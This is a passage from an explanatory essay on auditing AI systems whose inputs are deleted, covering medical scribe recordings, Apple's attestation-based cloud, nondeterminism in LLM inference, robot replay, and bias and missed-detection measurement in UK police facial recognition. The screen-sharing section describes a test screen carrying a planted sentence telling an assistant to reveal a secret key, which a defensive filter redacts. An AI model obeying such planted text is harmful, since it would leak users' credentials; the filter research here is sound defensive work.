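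The commissioner also recommends regular audits of the scribe's accuracy. An auditor cannot check accuracy properly from the notes alone, so the exceptions in both sets of guidance matter. A clinic could tell patients about the audits, keep a random sample of recordings for a few weeks, and have someone other than the treating doctor compare them with the notes.

Actual practice varies. Heidi, a scribe that some British doctors use, deletes the audio seven days after transcription, according to Kafico's *Heidi Scribe Patient Information Guide* (2025), so a patient who finds an error after that can't check it against the recording. In the United States, a class action accuses Dayton Children's Hospital of letting a scribe company take recordings offsite to improve its products, according to *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin,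 2026). Even where the audio is kept, a patient may not be able to get it. The AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge compared the audio to a doctor's handwritten notes. NHS England's guidance, by contrast, says that patients' right of access covers the recordings.

### A screen-sharing assistant

PerceptFence applies the same idea to an AI assistant that watches a user's screen. An engineer might share a screen to get help with a fault while a password or a customer's details are also visible. Negi and Beshane's design places a filter between the screen and the assistant, and logs the filter's decisions but not the screen's contents.

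In their example, the screen shows a support ticket number, a secret access key, and a planted sentence telling the assistant to reveal the key. The filter lets the ticket number through, replaces the key and the planted sentence with placeholders, and blocks the key from the assistant's memory. The log records these actions, along with hashes of the content. A hash chain links the entries, but it does not show whether someone has deleted entries from the end of the log.

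Such a log could show an auditor that the filter removed a key at a given time. It is much less informative about a key the filter missed, because there is no removal to record. Negi and Beshane tested the filter on 480 artificial screens, which they displayed in a browser and converted back to text. The text contained 968 readable secrets and personal details, of which the filter removed 889 and missed 79.

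Negi and Beshane could explain many of the misses because they still had the test screens. In nine cases involving private keys, the text-reading software had turned a row of hyphens into longer dashes, so the filter's rule no longer matched. They could not have found this from a log of decisions alone. The prototype handles only artificial data and has no live screen capture, so its error rate in real use could be quite different.

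The filter also removed useful text. On types of screen that were not used during its development, it kept only 76% of the task-relevant words and numbers. In one case it always deleted the address of the computer the engineer was trying to reach. A user would notice this kind of error much sooner than a missed secret, and the log would contain an entry for it.

Negi and Beshane also lost evidence of their own by keeping only a summary. They had run earlier tests of how AI models behaved behind the filter, but had saved only the total counts, not the individual prompts, responses or exact model versions. They could no longer check the totals, so they left those results out of the paper.

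## Keeping no input and testing the system instead

Video can leak, attackers can turn feature vectors back into faces, and a list of objects leaves out whatever the detector missed. People who put data protection first would therefore keep an exact copy of the robot's software instead of any input, and test that copy after an accident.

The privacy argument for keeping no input is hard to fault. A thief who takes the robot finds no pictures of the street, and police with a subpoena get none either, whereas Serve Robotics had footage to hand over. Storing no pictures also means the company cannot misuse them later if it changes its deletion policy or is slow to follow it.

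Tests can cover thousands of moments, including kinds of error that nobody has complained about, while a saved frame helps explain only one. If the detector misses a third of white canes in low sun, a few hundred trials will show it, but a video of the accident would show only that the robot hit this cane.

However, the investigator has to know exactly which software was running that afternoon, and the operator should not be the only source of that information.

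### Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs a cloud service on this principle, called Private Cloud Compute, for requests that are too demanding for the AI model on an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original 2024 design, in which a server deletes each request once it has returned the answer. The servers have no general-purpose logging, and only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance can leave them. Each server also encrypts its stored data with a random key that it never saves, so anything left behind becomes unreadable when the server restarts.

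Any company could promise this. Apple's users can check part of the promise through remote attestation, which works like this:

1. Apple hashes all the code in a new release and publishes the hashes in a public log. Apple cannot later remove the release from the log without outsiders being able to detect it.
2. When a server starts, a security chip lets it run only code that Apple has signed.
3. The server presents a signed statement of its code's hashes, which depends on a key built into the hardware.
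4. The phone checks the statement and looks for the same hashes in the public log.
5. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. If they do not match, it sends nothing.

Apple also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, and offers tools for running it on a Mac. An investigator who knows which release handled a request can therefore examine that release months later, when the request no longer exists.

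In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, while continuing to run it on Apple hardware. The new servers use NVIDIA graphics chips, Intel processors and a Google security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation of any component that could leak user data relies on at least two independent vendors. An attacker who compromises only one vendor therefore cannot defeat the checks (InfoQ, 2026). Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer and update its security guide later in the year.

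Outsiders have found both strengths and flaws. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, judged the design far better than many existing ones, but pointed out that the promise to retain no data could hold only if Apple used the system to run models and not to train them. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in how servers are configured that let an attacker redirect their telemetry to an outside computer. The researcher found it with Apple's public tools and received $150,000. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), lists software versions before 5E290.3 as affected.

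The discovery is a good argument for publishing software, because an outsider found a serious flaw without special access. But it also shows that attestation only identifies the software and doesn't prove that it works properly. Apple's quarterly outside audits have a similar gap. According to Apple, they cover how it sets up its servers and protects the information on them, but the auditor gives no opinion on the AI services. Someone harmed by a wrong answer would learn little from the audits.

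Attestation suits a phone better than a delivery robot. A phone can block data from going to a server that fails the check, and its owner may still have the request afterwards. Pedestrians have no such control over whether they appear in front of the robot's camera, and they don't have a copy of the frame.

An accident investigation agency could do the checking instead. Each time the robot started, it would send the agency a signed statement identifying its software, and the agency would keep a copy of every version. If the software takes up 5 gigabytes and the operator updates it weekly, a year of versions would fill 260 gigabytes, about as much as one robot's compressed video for seven working days. The agency would need only one set of copies for the whole fleet.

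The agency would still need the robot itself, because attestation does not reveal a scratched lens.

### What a replay needs

To replay a decision exactly, an investigator needs more than the software. The table shows what the example robot would have to keep.

| Needed for a replay | In the example robot | Can the operator keep it without keeping input? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers the detector learned in training | Yes |
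| Code | The camera driver, detector, planner and their libraries | Yes |
| Settings | The score above which the detector reports an object | Yes |
| Internal state | The objects the planner was already tracking | Only as a summary of earlier frames |
| Random seeds | The planner's seed | Yes |
| Timing | Which frame led to each motor command | Yes |
| Input | The frame | No |

The code has to include the exact mathematical libraries the robot used, and the investigator should also use the same type of chip. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) deals with pairs of programs that each give the same result every time but disagree with each other. An investigator with a newer library could therefore get a repeatable result that the robot never produced.

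*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a random seed controls the randomness built into a model's choices, but not small numerical differences in how the computer runs the calculation.

Internal state is the hardest item for an operator that wants to keep no input. If the planner tracks objects for five seconds, its state at three o'clock depends on the previous 150 frames, so saving the state means saving a summary of them. The investigator could instead start the replay five seconds early and let the state build up again, but would then need 150 reconstructed frames rather than one.

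### Rounding and batch size

Even with the original input, a rerun may not give the same decision. One reason is that neural networks add up long lists of numbers and the computer rounds along the way, so the order of the additions can change the total:

(*a* + *b*) + *c* ≠ *a* + (*b* + *c*)

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. It then adds another 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. One 16-bit number format common in language models is slightly less precise than this.

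These differences matter when a decision is close. If the robot reports objects that score above 0.5, rounding could push a cane that scores 0.5001 below the threshold, but it will not change the result for one that scores 0.9.

Language models make many close decisions, because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each choice affects the rest of the answer. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%.

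Yuan and colleagues ran four language models on 12 combinations of graphics chip, number of chips and *batch size*, which is the number of requests a server processes together. The models always chose the most probable token, so there was no deliberate randomness. With the 16-bit format, one model's score on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, and the length of its answers differed by up to 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, neither its score nor its answer lengths varied between setups.

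Batch size matters because a graphics chip may divide the additions among its cores differently when it has more requests to process. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows how large the effect can be. Researchers asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens, to zero. The model still gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

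The researchers then replaced the server's calculation programs with *batch-invariant* ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the new programs increased the time for 1,000 answers from 26 to 42 seconds.

Another common explanation, given by Yuan and colleagues, is thread timing. A chip runs many threads, or streams of instructions, at once. If each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions varies from run to run. Thinking Machines replies that a language model normally uses no such additions when producing an answer. The experiment supports Thinking Machines, because removing the dependence on batch size was enough to remove all the variation.

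This matters for an audit because a single rerun can miss a rare result. If the investigated answer was one of the eight with "New York City", a rerun on the same busy server would have a 99% chance of giving "Queens" instead, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the system never answered "New York City". It is better to rerun the system many times and report how often each result appears.

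### How repeatable servers are now

Programs for running language models now offer repeatable modes, but most of these modes are slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, one widely used program, compared with 62% for the Thinking Machines version. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could force a whole batch through slower calculations and cut the server's output by 56%. It suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly use these modes for debugging and checking.

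The repeatable modes do not always work, either. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested SGLang and its rival vLLM by running the same prompts in different batches and having the server process them in pieces of different sizes. They compared the raw scores from which the model chooses its next token, and counted a match only if every bit was the same. The table shows the matches for one small model, Gemma 3 4B. For each repeatable mode, it gives the figures for the better of two versions.

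| Program | Different batches | Different pieces |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 24% | 0% |
| vLLM, repeatable mode | 82% | 0% |
| SGLang, ordinary | 27% | 47% |
| SGLang, repeatable mode | 86% | 78% |
| Vosti | 100% | 100% |

With a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, both repeatable modes matched every time in these two tests. An operator therefore has to test the mode with the model it uses. A mismatch in the scores can change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied.

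Qin and colleagues' program, Vosti, produced matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It always adds numbers in the same order, and a computer-checked proof covers its scheduling and calculations under stated assumptions. It is faster than vLLM's repeatable mode when producing text, but slower than the ordinary modes and SGLang's repeatable mode.

The investigator may also use a different graphics chip from the operator. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses this with a method that sets the order of additions based only on the size of the calculation. The result should then be identical on different chips for batches of 1 to 64 requests, as long as each chip follows the standard for 32-bit arithmetic.

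According to *DiFR* (2025), a verifier can rerun a request once and check for an exact match if the model, software and hardware are all the same and the calculations are batch-invariant. Real services often use several types of chip and their own software, so operators that want this kind of check have to plan for it.

### Timing in robots

Batch size is less of a problem for the delivery robot, because its detector processes one frame at a time on the same chip. It would become a problem if the robots sent their frames to a shared server.

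The bigger problem is that a robot runs several programs at once. Many robots use ROS 2, a software framework in which programs such as the detector and planner exchange messages. When several messages arrive at nearly the same time, ROS 2 starts with whichever is ready first, as *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) explains. So small delays can change the order in which ROS 2 handles messages.

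*One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planner that computes a command every 20 milliseconds from the latest detected objects. In one run, the detector takes a little longer than usual, so the planner computes the command at 40 milliseconds from image 2 instead of image 3. If that command causes a fault, developers may have to repeat the test many times before they see the fault again.

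Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026), in *RSLCPP*, measured how much this matters in practice. They ran a program that works out a car's position from a lidar recording of a drive, repeating the run 100 times on each of four processors. On one processor, the result was the same every time. On two, the results varied noticeably from run to run, and the fourth was so slow that the program lost track of the car. When the researchers ran all the programs in a fixed order, every run on every processor gave the same result.

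If the delivery robot uses the previous frame instead of the latest one, it acts on information that is 33 milliseconds out of date. The robot moves more than five centimetres in that time, which could determine whether its wheel clips a cane.

A fixed order makes replays consistent, but the programs may have run in a different order on the street. Sagmeister and colleagues designed their tool for research and debugging, not for robots in use. The robot should therefore log which frame number led to each command. At 30 commands a second and eight bytes per command, the log grows by less than a megabyte an hour, and it contains no images of faces.

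A more thorough solution is to fix the timing in the robot as well. Huang and colleagues have each program read its input at a set time and pass on its output after a set delay, even if it finishes early. Carmakers' software already uses a similar rule. The robot would react slightly later on average, but its behaviour would no longer depend on small delays, as long as every program finished in time.

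### Replaying compressed video

Some operators discard the model's exact input but keep a compressed video, and a shop camera may also have recorded the street. Running the detector on either video doesn't reliably show what it did with the original input. It may detect something it originally missed, or miss something it originally detected.

*Impact of Video Compression Artifacts on Fisheye Camera Visual Perception Tasks* (2024) found that compressing video tenfold had almost no effect on a detector. Compressing it more than 80-fold reduced a standard accuracy score by 1–2% in tests with stationary cameras. The example robot has a moving camera and compresses its video about 187-fold.

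Compression may reduce detection of thin objects by more than the average suggests. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025), bicycles became nearly undetectable in low-quality video compressed with H.265, a common method, and a white cane is thinner than a bicycle's frame. *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks* (2026) also found that detection from camera images dropped significantly as compression increased.

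But *A Structured Analysis of the Video Degradation Effects* (2021) unexpectedly found that a pedestrian detector did better after compression. A replay could therefore miss a cane that the robot detected on the street, or detect one that the robot missed.

The investigator can measure this error beforehand. The robot films some staged scenes with canes and saves both the exact input and the compressed video, and the investigator runs the detector on both versions. The compressed video from the accident is fairly good evidence if the two results agree in 97% of scenes, but weak evidence if they agree in only 70%.

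### Tests without the original input

When no video exists, the investigator's simplest substitute is a recorded test set, a collection of pictures or videos that people have labeled with the correct answers. For the delivery robot, volunteers with white canes could agree to be filmed in different places and weather, so nobody would have to film the public. Suppose the robot's software misses 20 of 400 canes (5%) in ordinary light and 35 of 100 (35%) in low sun. That difference is strong evidence that low sun is a weakness.

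An outside body should keep the test set secret. If the operator can train its detector on the test videos, it may do much better in the test than on the street. A recorded test also bypasses the robot's camera, so it will not reveal a dirty lens or a slow processor.

A *planted test* does include the camera. It means sending known people, objects or signals past a live system to see how often it responds correctly, as the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory did with police face scanning. For the robot, a tester could hold a cane in its path 100 times. If it responds correctly every time, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 3% of canes in those conditions, because a robot that missed 3% would pass all 100 trials less than 5% of the time:

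0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

The conditions matter as much as the number of trials. At three o'clock on the next clear afternoon, the sun will be almost where it was during the accident. If the agency has the robot by then, it can repeat the encounter on the same pavement with the same lens and nearly the same glare. A month later, the sun may be several degrees higher or lower.

Some incidents are too dangerous to repeat, such as the one in Tallinn, where a bus had to brake sharply. An investigator can instead rebuild the scene in a simulator from other evidence. For the clipped cane, the time and place give the position of the sun, and a laser scan gives the shape of the pavement. Telemetry shows the robot's path, while the pedestrian, other witnesses and shop cameras help establish where the cane was. A graphics program then produces the frames the camera would have captured, with realistic lens flare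 and noise, and the investigator runs the robot's software on them.

Some details will remain unknown, such as the angle of the cane or the amount of dirt on the lens, so the investigator varies them over hundreds of runs and counts how often the robot fails. In Tallinn, this method could test Starship's explanation that lighting and the position of the signals made the robot misread the red light. If the simulated robot made the mistake often with the illuminated advertisement on and rarely with it off, the explanation would be more believable.

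Simulators also have problems with repeatability. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that repeated runs in CARLA, a popular driving simulator, differed significantly even with the same starting conditions. Collisions were a major cause of the variation, so a simulated collision is less reliable than the seconds before it. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes similar problems in several common simulators.

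The driving software can also cause variation. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) tested Baidu's Apollo software with simulated pedestrians and could not fully reproduce many of Apollo's failures, mainly because the software did not behave the same way each time.

Repeated runs deal with random variation, but not with a simulator that consistently draws glare too strongly. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) recommends using more than one simulator and giving more weight to results they agree on. Two simulators can still have the same flaw, so the investigator should also photograph some real glare with the robot's camera and compare it with the simulated glare.

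### Glare or an obstructed view

Suppose the investigator thinks the robot clipped the cane either because glare washed out the picture or because something on the pavement blocked the robot's view of the cane. In simulation, the robot hits the cane in 60% of runs with glare but only 3% of runs with a blocked view, perhaps because it usually slows down when it cannot see ahead.

If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability of glare follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability with new evidence:

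P(glare | collision) = (0.60 × 0.5) / (0.60 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95

The robot would hit the cane 60 times in 100 encounters with glare and 3 times in 100 encounters with an obstructed view. Glare would cause 60 of the 63 collisions, or 95%.

This figure depends heavily on the assumed prior chance of glare. If the afternoon was mostly cloudy and that chance was only 10%, the figure falls to 69%. If the chance was 1%, it falls to 17%. A weather record or a shop camera that shows the sky may therefore improve the answer more than another thousand simulations.

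The number of runs matters too. If the 3% comes from three failures in 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. Even if the 60% is right, the probability of glare could then be between 88% and 99%. More runs would narrow this range, but would not correct a simulator that exaggerates glare. If the true failure rate with glare were 6% rather than 60%, the probability would be 67%.

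The calculation also leaves out any explanation the investigator did not think of. Suppose a smeared lens was just as likely beforehand as glare or an obstructed view, and also causes a collision in 60% of runs. The probability of glare then drops to 49%, even though the original simulations were perfectly accurate. Examining the robot's lens could rule out a smear, if nobody has cleaned it since the collision.

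Even if 95% is right, an obstructed view would be the cause of about one in 20 collisions with the same evidence, and the tests could not show which ones. A single saved frame from a collision would probably show whether the view was obstructed. The operator needs less certainty to decide what to repair, because a robot that hits a cane in 60% of runs with glare needs fixing whatever caused the collision that afternoon.

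## Errors that set off no record: evidence from police face scanning

An investigator can run tests on the delivery robot because a pedestrian phoned to complain. Most missed detections bring no complaint. If a missing child walks past a police face-scanning camera and the software does not recognise the child, neither the family nor the officers find out that the child was there.

Police face scanning is useful for studying such errors because British forces publish counts of their alerts and two research teams have measured how often the same software misses people.

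### What the police keep and what they delete

In live facial recognition, cameras on a police van film everyone who walks past. Software finds each face, turns it into a feature vector and compares it with the vectors of people on a watchlist, such as suspects, people who have breached court orders and missing people. If the similarity score for a comparison reaches a threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the camera image with the watchlist picture and decides whether colleagues should stop the person.

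If the score stays below the threshold, the software deletes the face. Essex Police told the Data Ethics Committee (2025), a local advisory body, that this happens within 0.4 seconds. Deletion protects the great majority of passers-by, whom the police have no reason to look for, but it also removes the face of anyone the software should have recognised but missed.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
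| Person on the watchlist | Correct alert, record kept | Missed detection, face deleted |
| Person not on the watchlist | False alert, record kept | Correct result, face deleted |

Two rates describe how well the system works. The false alert rate is the share of people not on the list who set off an alert. An auditor can estimate it from the police log, because the system counts the faces it scans and nearly all of them are of people not on the list. The identification rate is the share of listed people whom the system recognises as they pass. If ten pass and the system recognises nine, the rate is 90%. The log records only the nine, so an auditor cannot calculate this rate from it. A low false alert rate does not show that the system recognises listed people, because a system that never gave an alert would have a false alert rate of zero.

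### The Bridges case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court over two days on which he believed its cameras had scanned his face. The Court of Appeal decided the case in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). By then the force had used its system about 50 times and may have scanned 500,000 faces. It deleted unmatched faces at once and pictures that triggered an alert within 24 hours. It kept a report on each match and the cameras' ordinary video for 31 days.

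One of Bridges's arguments relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes. In reply, the force offered figures from a police constable, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed about a year of deployments. The system had given 290 alerts, 82 correct and 208 false. Edgell classed 98% of the people behind the correct alerts as "white north European", and 98.5% of those behind the false ones. He concluded that he had seen no bias.

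The judges explained in paragraphs 189 to 191 that this was not enough because Edgell had counted only people who set off alerts. To check for bias, the force would have to know the race and sex of everyone whose face the cameras had captured, and it had deleted nearly all of that data.

Edgell's figures can't show whether white people had a higher or lower false alert rate than everyone else, because that depends on the makeup of the crowd. If 98.5% of the 208 false alerts involved white people, about three involved anyone else. If everyone else made up 10% of the crowd, their false alert rate was about an eighth of the rate for white people. If they made up only 0.5%, their rate was nearly three times as high as the rate for white people.

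The court accepted the force's argument that it could not have the missing information because the data was deleted to protect privacy. That was a little generous, since the force had kept the ordinary video for a month each time, and someone could have used a sample of it to estimate the make-up of the crowd. This estimate would have helped with false alerts but not with missed detections, for which the force also needed to know how many people on the watchlist had walked past.

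The Court of Appeal held that the force should have taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, by testing it or having someone independent do so. The force had never done either. The court did not ask it to keep images of everyone's face. The manufacturer would not release details of the faces used to train the software. The court found this commercially understandable, but said it did not excuse the force from its own duty.

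Having an officer check every alert was not enough either. The judges pointed out that people make mistakes too when they identify faces. An officer who checks alerts also never sees the people the system missed.

The court found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased, but it did not find that the software was biased. The police could keep the deletion rule if they got their evidence from somewhere else. This is close to the view that an operator should keep no input and test the system instead.

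### The Essex log

Essex Police has used live facial recognition regularly since August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. The force's first 38 deployments produced 383,356 match attempts and one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*.

The force had four false alerts in 76 deployments before it paused in August 2025. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the detective superintendent who authorises deployments, describes each one. In the October 2024 case, someone had loaded a thumbnail onto the watchlist instead of the original picture. The first of three more, in August 2025, involved another tiny picture. The second scored 55.19 against a threshold of 55, and the two people did look alike. The third scored 75.46 and came from a good-sized picture of a missing child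 in profile.

With these records, the force could trace two errors to poor pictures and have Corsight block such pictures in future. Outsiders can also use them to check the force's claims. Essex Police says on its website that poor pictures caused all four false alerts, but the record of the missing child's picture makes this doubtful.

The log has no such entries for missed detections. When the Data Ethics Committee asked how the force ensured that it did not treat groups differently, the force replied that it could not determine whom the software had missed.

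### Two tests, two answers

A planted test can measure missed detections, because the testers know how many people on the watchlist they sent past the camera. In February 2025 a University of Cambridge team that included the criminologist Matt Bland ran one in Chelmsford. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that 188 actors walked past police vans that were scanning the public. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the force's usual threshold of 55.

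The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 89%, for the same threshold. The Laboratory used video from 2022, when 401 recruits walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times each. Staff scanned a barcode on each recruit's badge for every walk, so the researchers could count the walks without relying on the face recognition software. They then ran Corsight's software on the saved video, with a watchlist of the recruits' photographs and about 180,000 police custody pictures.

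The gap is far too large to be chance. Even if each of the 188 actors had passed the camera only once, the margin of error on the Cambridge figure would be about seven percentage points. The threshold setting cannot explain the gap either, since raising it from 45 to 63 in the Laboratory's test lowered the identification rate only from 94% to 83%.

In December 2025 the Data Ethics Committee advised the force to bring the two teams together and ask them why their results differed. The Laboratory's method suggests some reasons why its figure is high:

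- Photographers took the recruits' watchlist pictures on the same day as the walks, face on and in even light. Pictures on a real watchlist may be years old.
- Staff told the recruits to stay within the camera's range and not to look down at their phones as they approached.
- All five days were bright and sunny.
- The cameras belonged to other police forces, so the test left out any weakness in how Essex sets up its own.

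Light and location made some difference in the Laboratory's test, where the rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. Even the lowest rate was far higher than Chelmsford's, so weather alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two tests.

The Cambridge figure is better evidence for the Essex vans as they were in early 2025, because it includes the effect of the vans' own cameras. The Laboratory's figure shows how well the software can perform with good pictures and cooperative people. Wanted people are likely to be less cooperative than either group of volunteers.

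### Ethnicity and sex

In both tests the software recognised Black men best. At threshold 55, the Laboratory found identification rates of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men. Bland's team found that if 100 Black and 100 white people on the list walked past, the system would identify about ten more of the Black people. The system also identified men more often than women.

The Cambridge team called the difference by ethnicity statistically significant and the National Physical Laboratory did not, but the Laboratory's result does not rule out a real difference. Its average was 90.8% for Black recruits and 87.6% for white recruits, and the margins of error allow anything from a rate one point higher for white people to one seven points higher for Black people. The Laboratory acknowledges that more Black recruits came on the day with the best results, so part of the difference may be due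 to the conditions that day.

Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black, and that this warrants further investigation. A higher identification rate means a higher chance of arrest. The police cannot detect such a difference from their log. If 60 of the people who triggered the alerts are Black and 50 are white, the software may recognise Black people more readily, or more Black people on the list may have walked past.

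Essex Police reports in *Live Facial Recognition*, its account of the two studies, that it checked the results of earlier deployments and found no sign of a disparity after an alert, a stop or an arrest. This check has the same weakness as Edgell's figures in the Bridges case, because it covers only people who set off an alert. The force also says it does not normally collect demographic data on its watchlists.

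The evidence on false alerts is thin because there were so few. In the Cambridge test, the system misidentified six people, and four of them were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the actors. That would happen by chance about 4% of the time. In the Laboratory's test at threshold 55, three recruits set off false alerts, and none of them was white. At thresholds of 50 and below, the differences became statistically significant, with the highest false alert rate among Black women.

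The Cambridge report recommended a lower threshold, at which the system would miss fewer of the people on the list. A lower threshold would also produce more false alerts, and the Laboratory's results suggest that the extra ones would fall mostly on Black people, and on Black women in particular.

### The pause and the restart

Essex Police stopped scanning after 26 August 2025. Jennings attributes the pause to the three false alerts that month and the Cambridge results. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator.

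During the pause, Corsight changed its software to reduce the difference between groups. It also raised the minimum size of a face in the video from 50 to 60 pixels, and set a minimum of 100 pixels for watchlist pictures. These limits should prevent some false alerts, but they may also cause some missed detections, because the system now ignores faces it would previously have tried to match.

The force kept the threshold at 55 on the advice of Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. Taylor said that lowering it to 51 would identify 1.7% more people but increase false alerts by 0.23%, which was not necessarily worth it. The 0.23% figure is misleading for Essex because it matches the National Physical Laboratory's results for a watchlist of 180,000 pictures, while Essex uses about 2,000. The Laboratory expects false alerts to fall in proportion to the size of the list, so the increase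 in Essex would be about 0.0026%, or two or three extra false alerts per 100,000 passers-by rather than 230.

Essex Police resumed scanning in spring 2026. Over the next 22 deployments, they scanned 353,000 faces, which produced 173 alerts, 143 stops and 57 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches*.

The absence of false matches is good news, with two reservations. In 30 cases there was an alert but no stop, so an officer may have judged the match only by comparing pictures. Policing Insight cites two standard tests of this skill, in which people had error rates of up to 32.5% and 34%. Essex Police's published deployment log also lists one incorrect stop on a day with no incorrect alerts, and gives no explanation.

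### Twenty-one people or 168

How many people on the watchlist walked past in those 22 deployments without setting off an alert? If the identification rate is *r* and all 173 alerts were correct, the number of missed people is

173 × (1 − *r*) / *r*

| | Laboratory's rate, 89% | Cambridge's rate, 50.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 173 | 173 |
| Listed people who walked past | 194 | 341 |
| Missed | 21 | 168 |

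The police log would be the same in both cases. It would also be the same if the rate were 20% and the system had missed nearly 700 people.

The calculation assumes that a rate from one of the tests applies on the streets of Essex in 2026, and that each alert was for a different person. There is reason to doubt the first assumption, because the Laboratory's false alert rate, which can be checked against the log, did not carry over. With a list of 1,800 pictures, the Laboratory expected one false alert for every 57,000 people. At that rate, the 2.59 million faces scanned before the pause would have produced about 45 false alerts, but the force recorded four. The system may have counted some people several times, and the Laboratory's false alerts at this threshold all came from Black and Asian recruits, while most people in Essex are white. The identification rate could be off by just as much,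 in either direction, and no one could detect the error from the log.

### London and the High Court

The Metropolitan Police, which covers most of London, scans far more faces, using software from a different company, NEC. Its annual report for the year to September 2025 lists more than three million faces scanned, 2,077 alerts, ten false alerts and 962 arrests. Wilding and Booth report a Home Office count of more than 1,300 arrests in London between January 2024 and September 2025, including for rape and domestic abuse. None of these figures measures how many wanted people walked past the cameras unrecognised.

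Eight of the ten people in the London false alerts were Black. As in the Bridges case, the police did not know the make-up of the crowd, but even if 40% of the people who passed had been Black, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. The software may not be the cause, because false matches also depend on who is on the watchlist. If the list contains many Black people, a Black passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it.

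Missed detections allow no such reasoning and rarely lead to a court case. A person the software fails to recognise has no reason to sue, and anyone that person later harms is unlikely to know about the camera. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, could challenge the Metropolitan Police because officers had stopped him after a false alert near London Bridge in 2024. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the force's policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The High Court ruled in 2026, and police forces have drawn support from its decisions. Essex Police, for example, says in its revised procedure that the court recently declared one element appropriate.

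The police have a reasonable case for the technology. False alerts are rare, an officer checks each one, and the system deletes most people's face data in under a second. Essex Police compares the system to an officer who stands in a busy street with pictures of 1,000 people and tries to spot them. That officer would also miss people and have no record of the misses.

Opponents object to more than the errors. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, London Assembly member Garbett (2026) argues that the police use the cameras disproportionately against Black people, and mainly to make arrests for theft rather than violence. Garbett also points out that the watchlists include children. Big Brother Watch calls everyday use of the technology authoritarian and ineffective, and accuses Essex Police of deploying a system the force had not tested.

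That last charge goes slightly too far, because Essex spent two days in July 2024 testing the system with officers of different ages and ethnicities. But those tests found it safe at a threshold of 45, and the force then chose 55, at which the software misses more people. The force had been scanning the public for six months before anyone measured how many people the software missed at that setting. An earlier version of the force's equality assessment relied on tests of other forces' software, according to experts quoted by Computer Weekly. After the Bridges judgment, the force should have known that relying on those tests was inadequate.

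### Looking for the people the system missed

The force had found a way to look for missed detections a year before it told the committee that it could not determine whom the software had missed. After the false alert of October 2024, staff ran that day's ordinary video, which the force keeps for up to 31 days, against the same watchlist with the threshold lowered to 40. They got nine alerts, of which five matched the live ones and four were new. In the pictures, the four looked like people on the watchlist, though Jennings says this was not conclusive.

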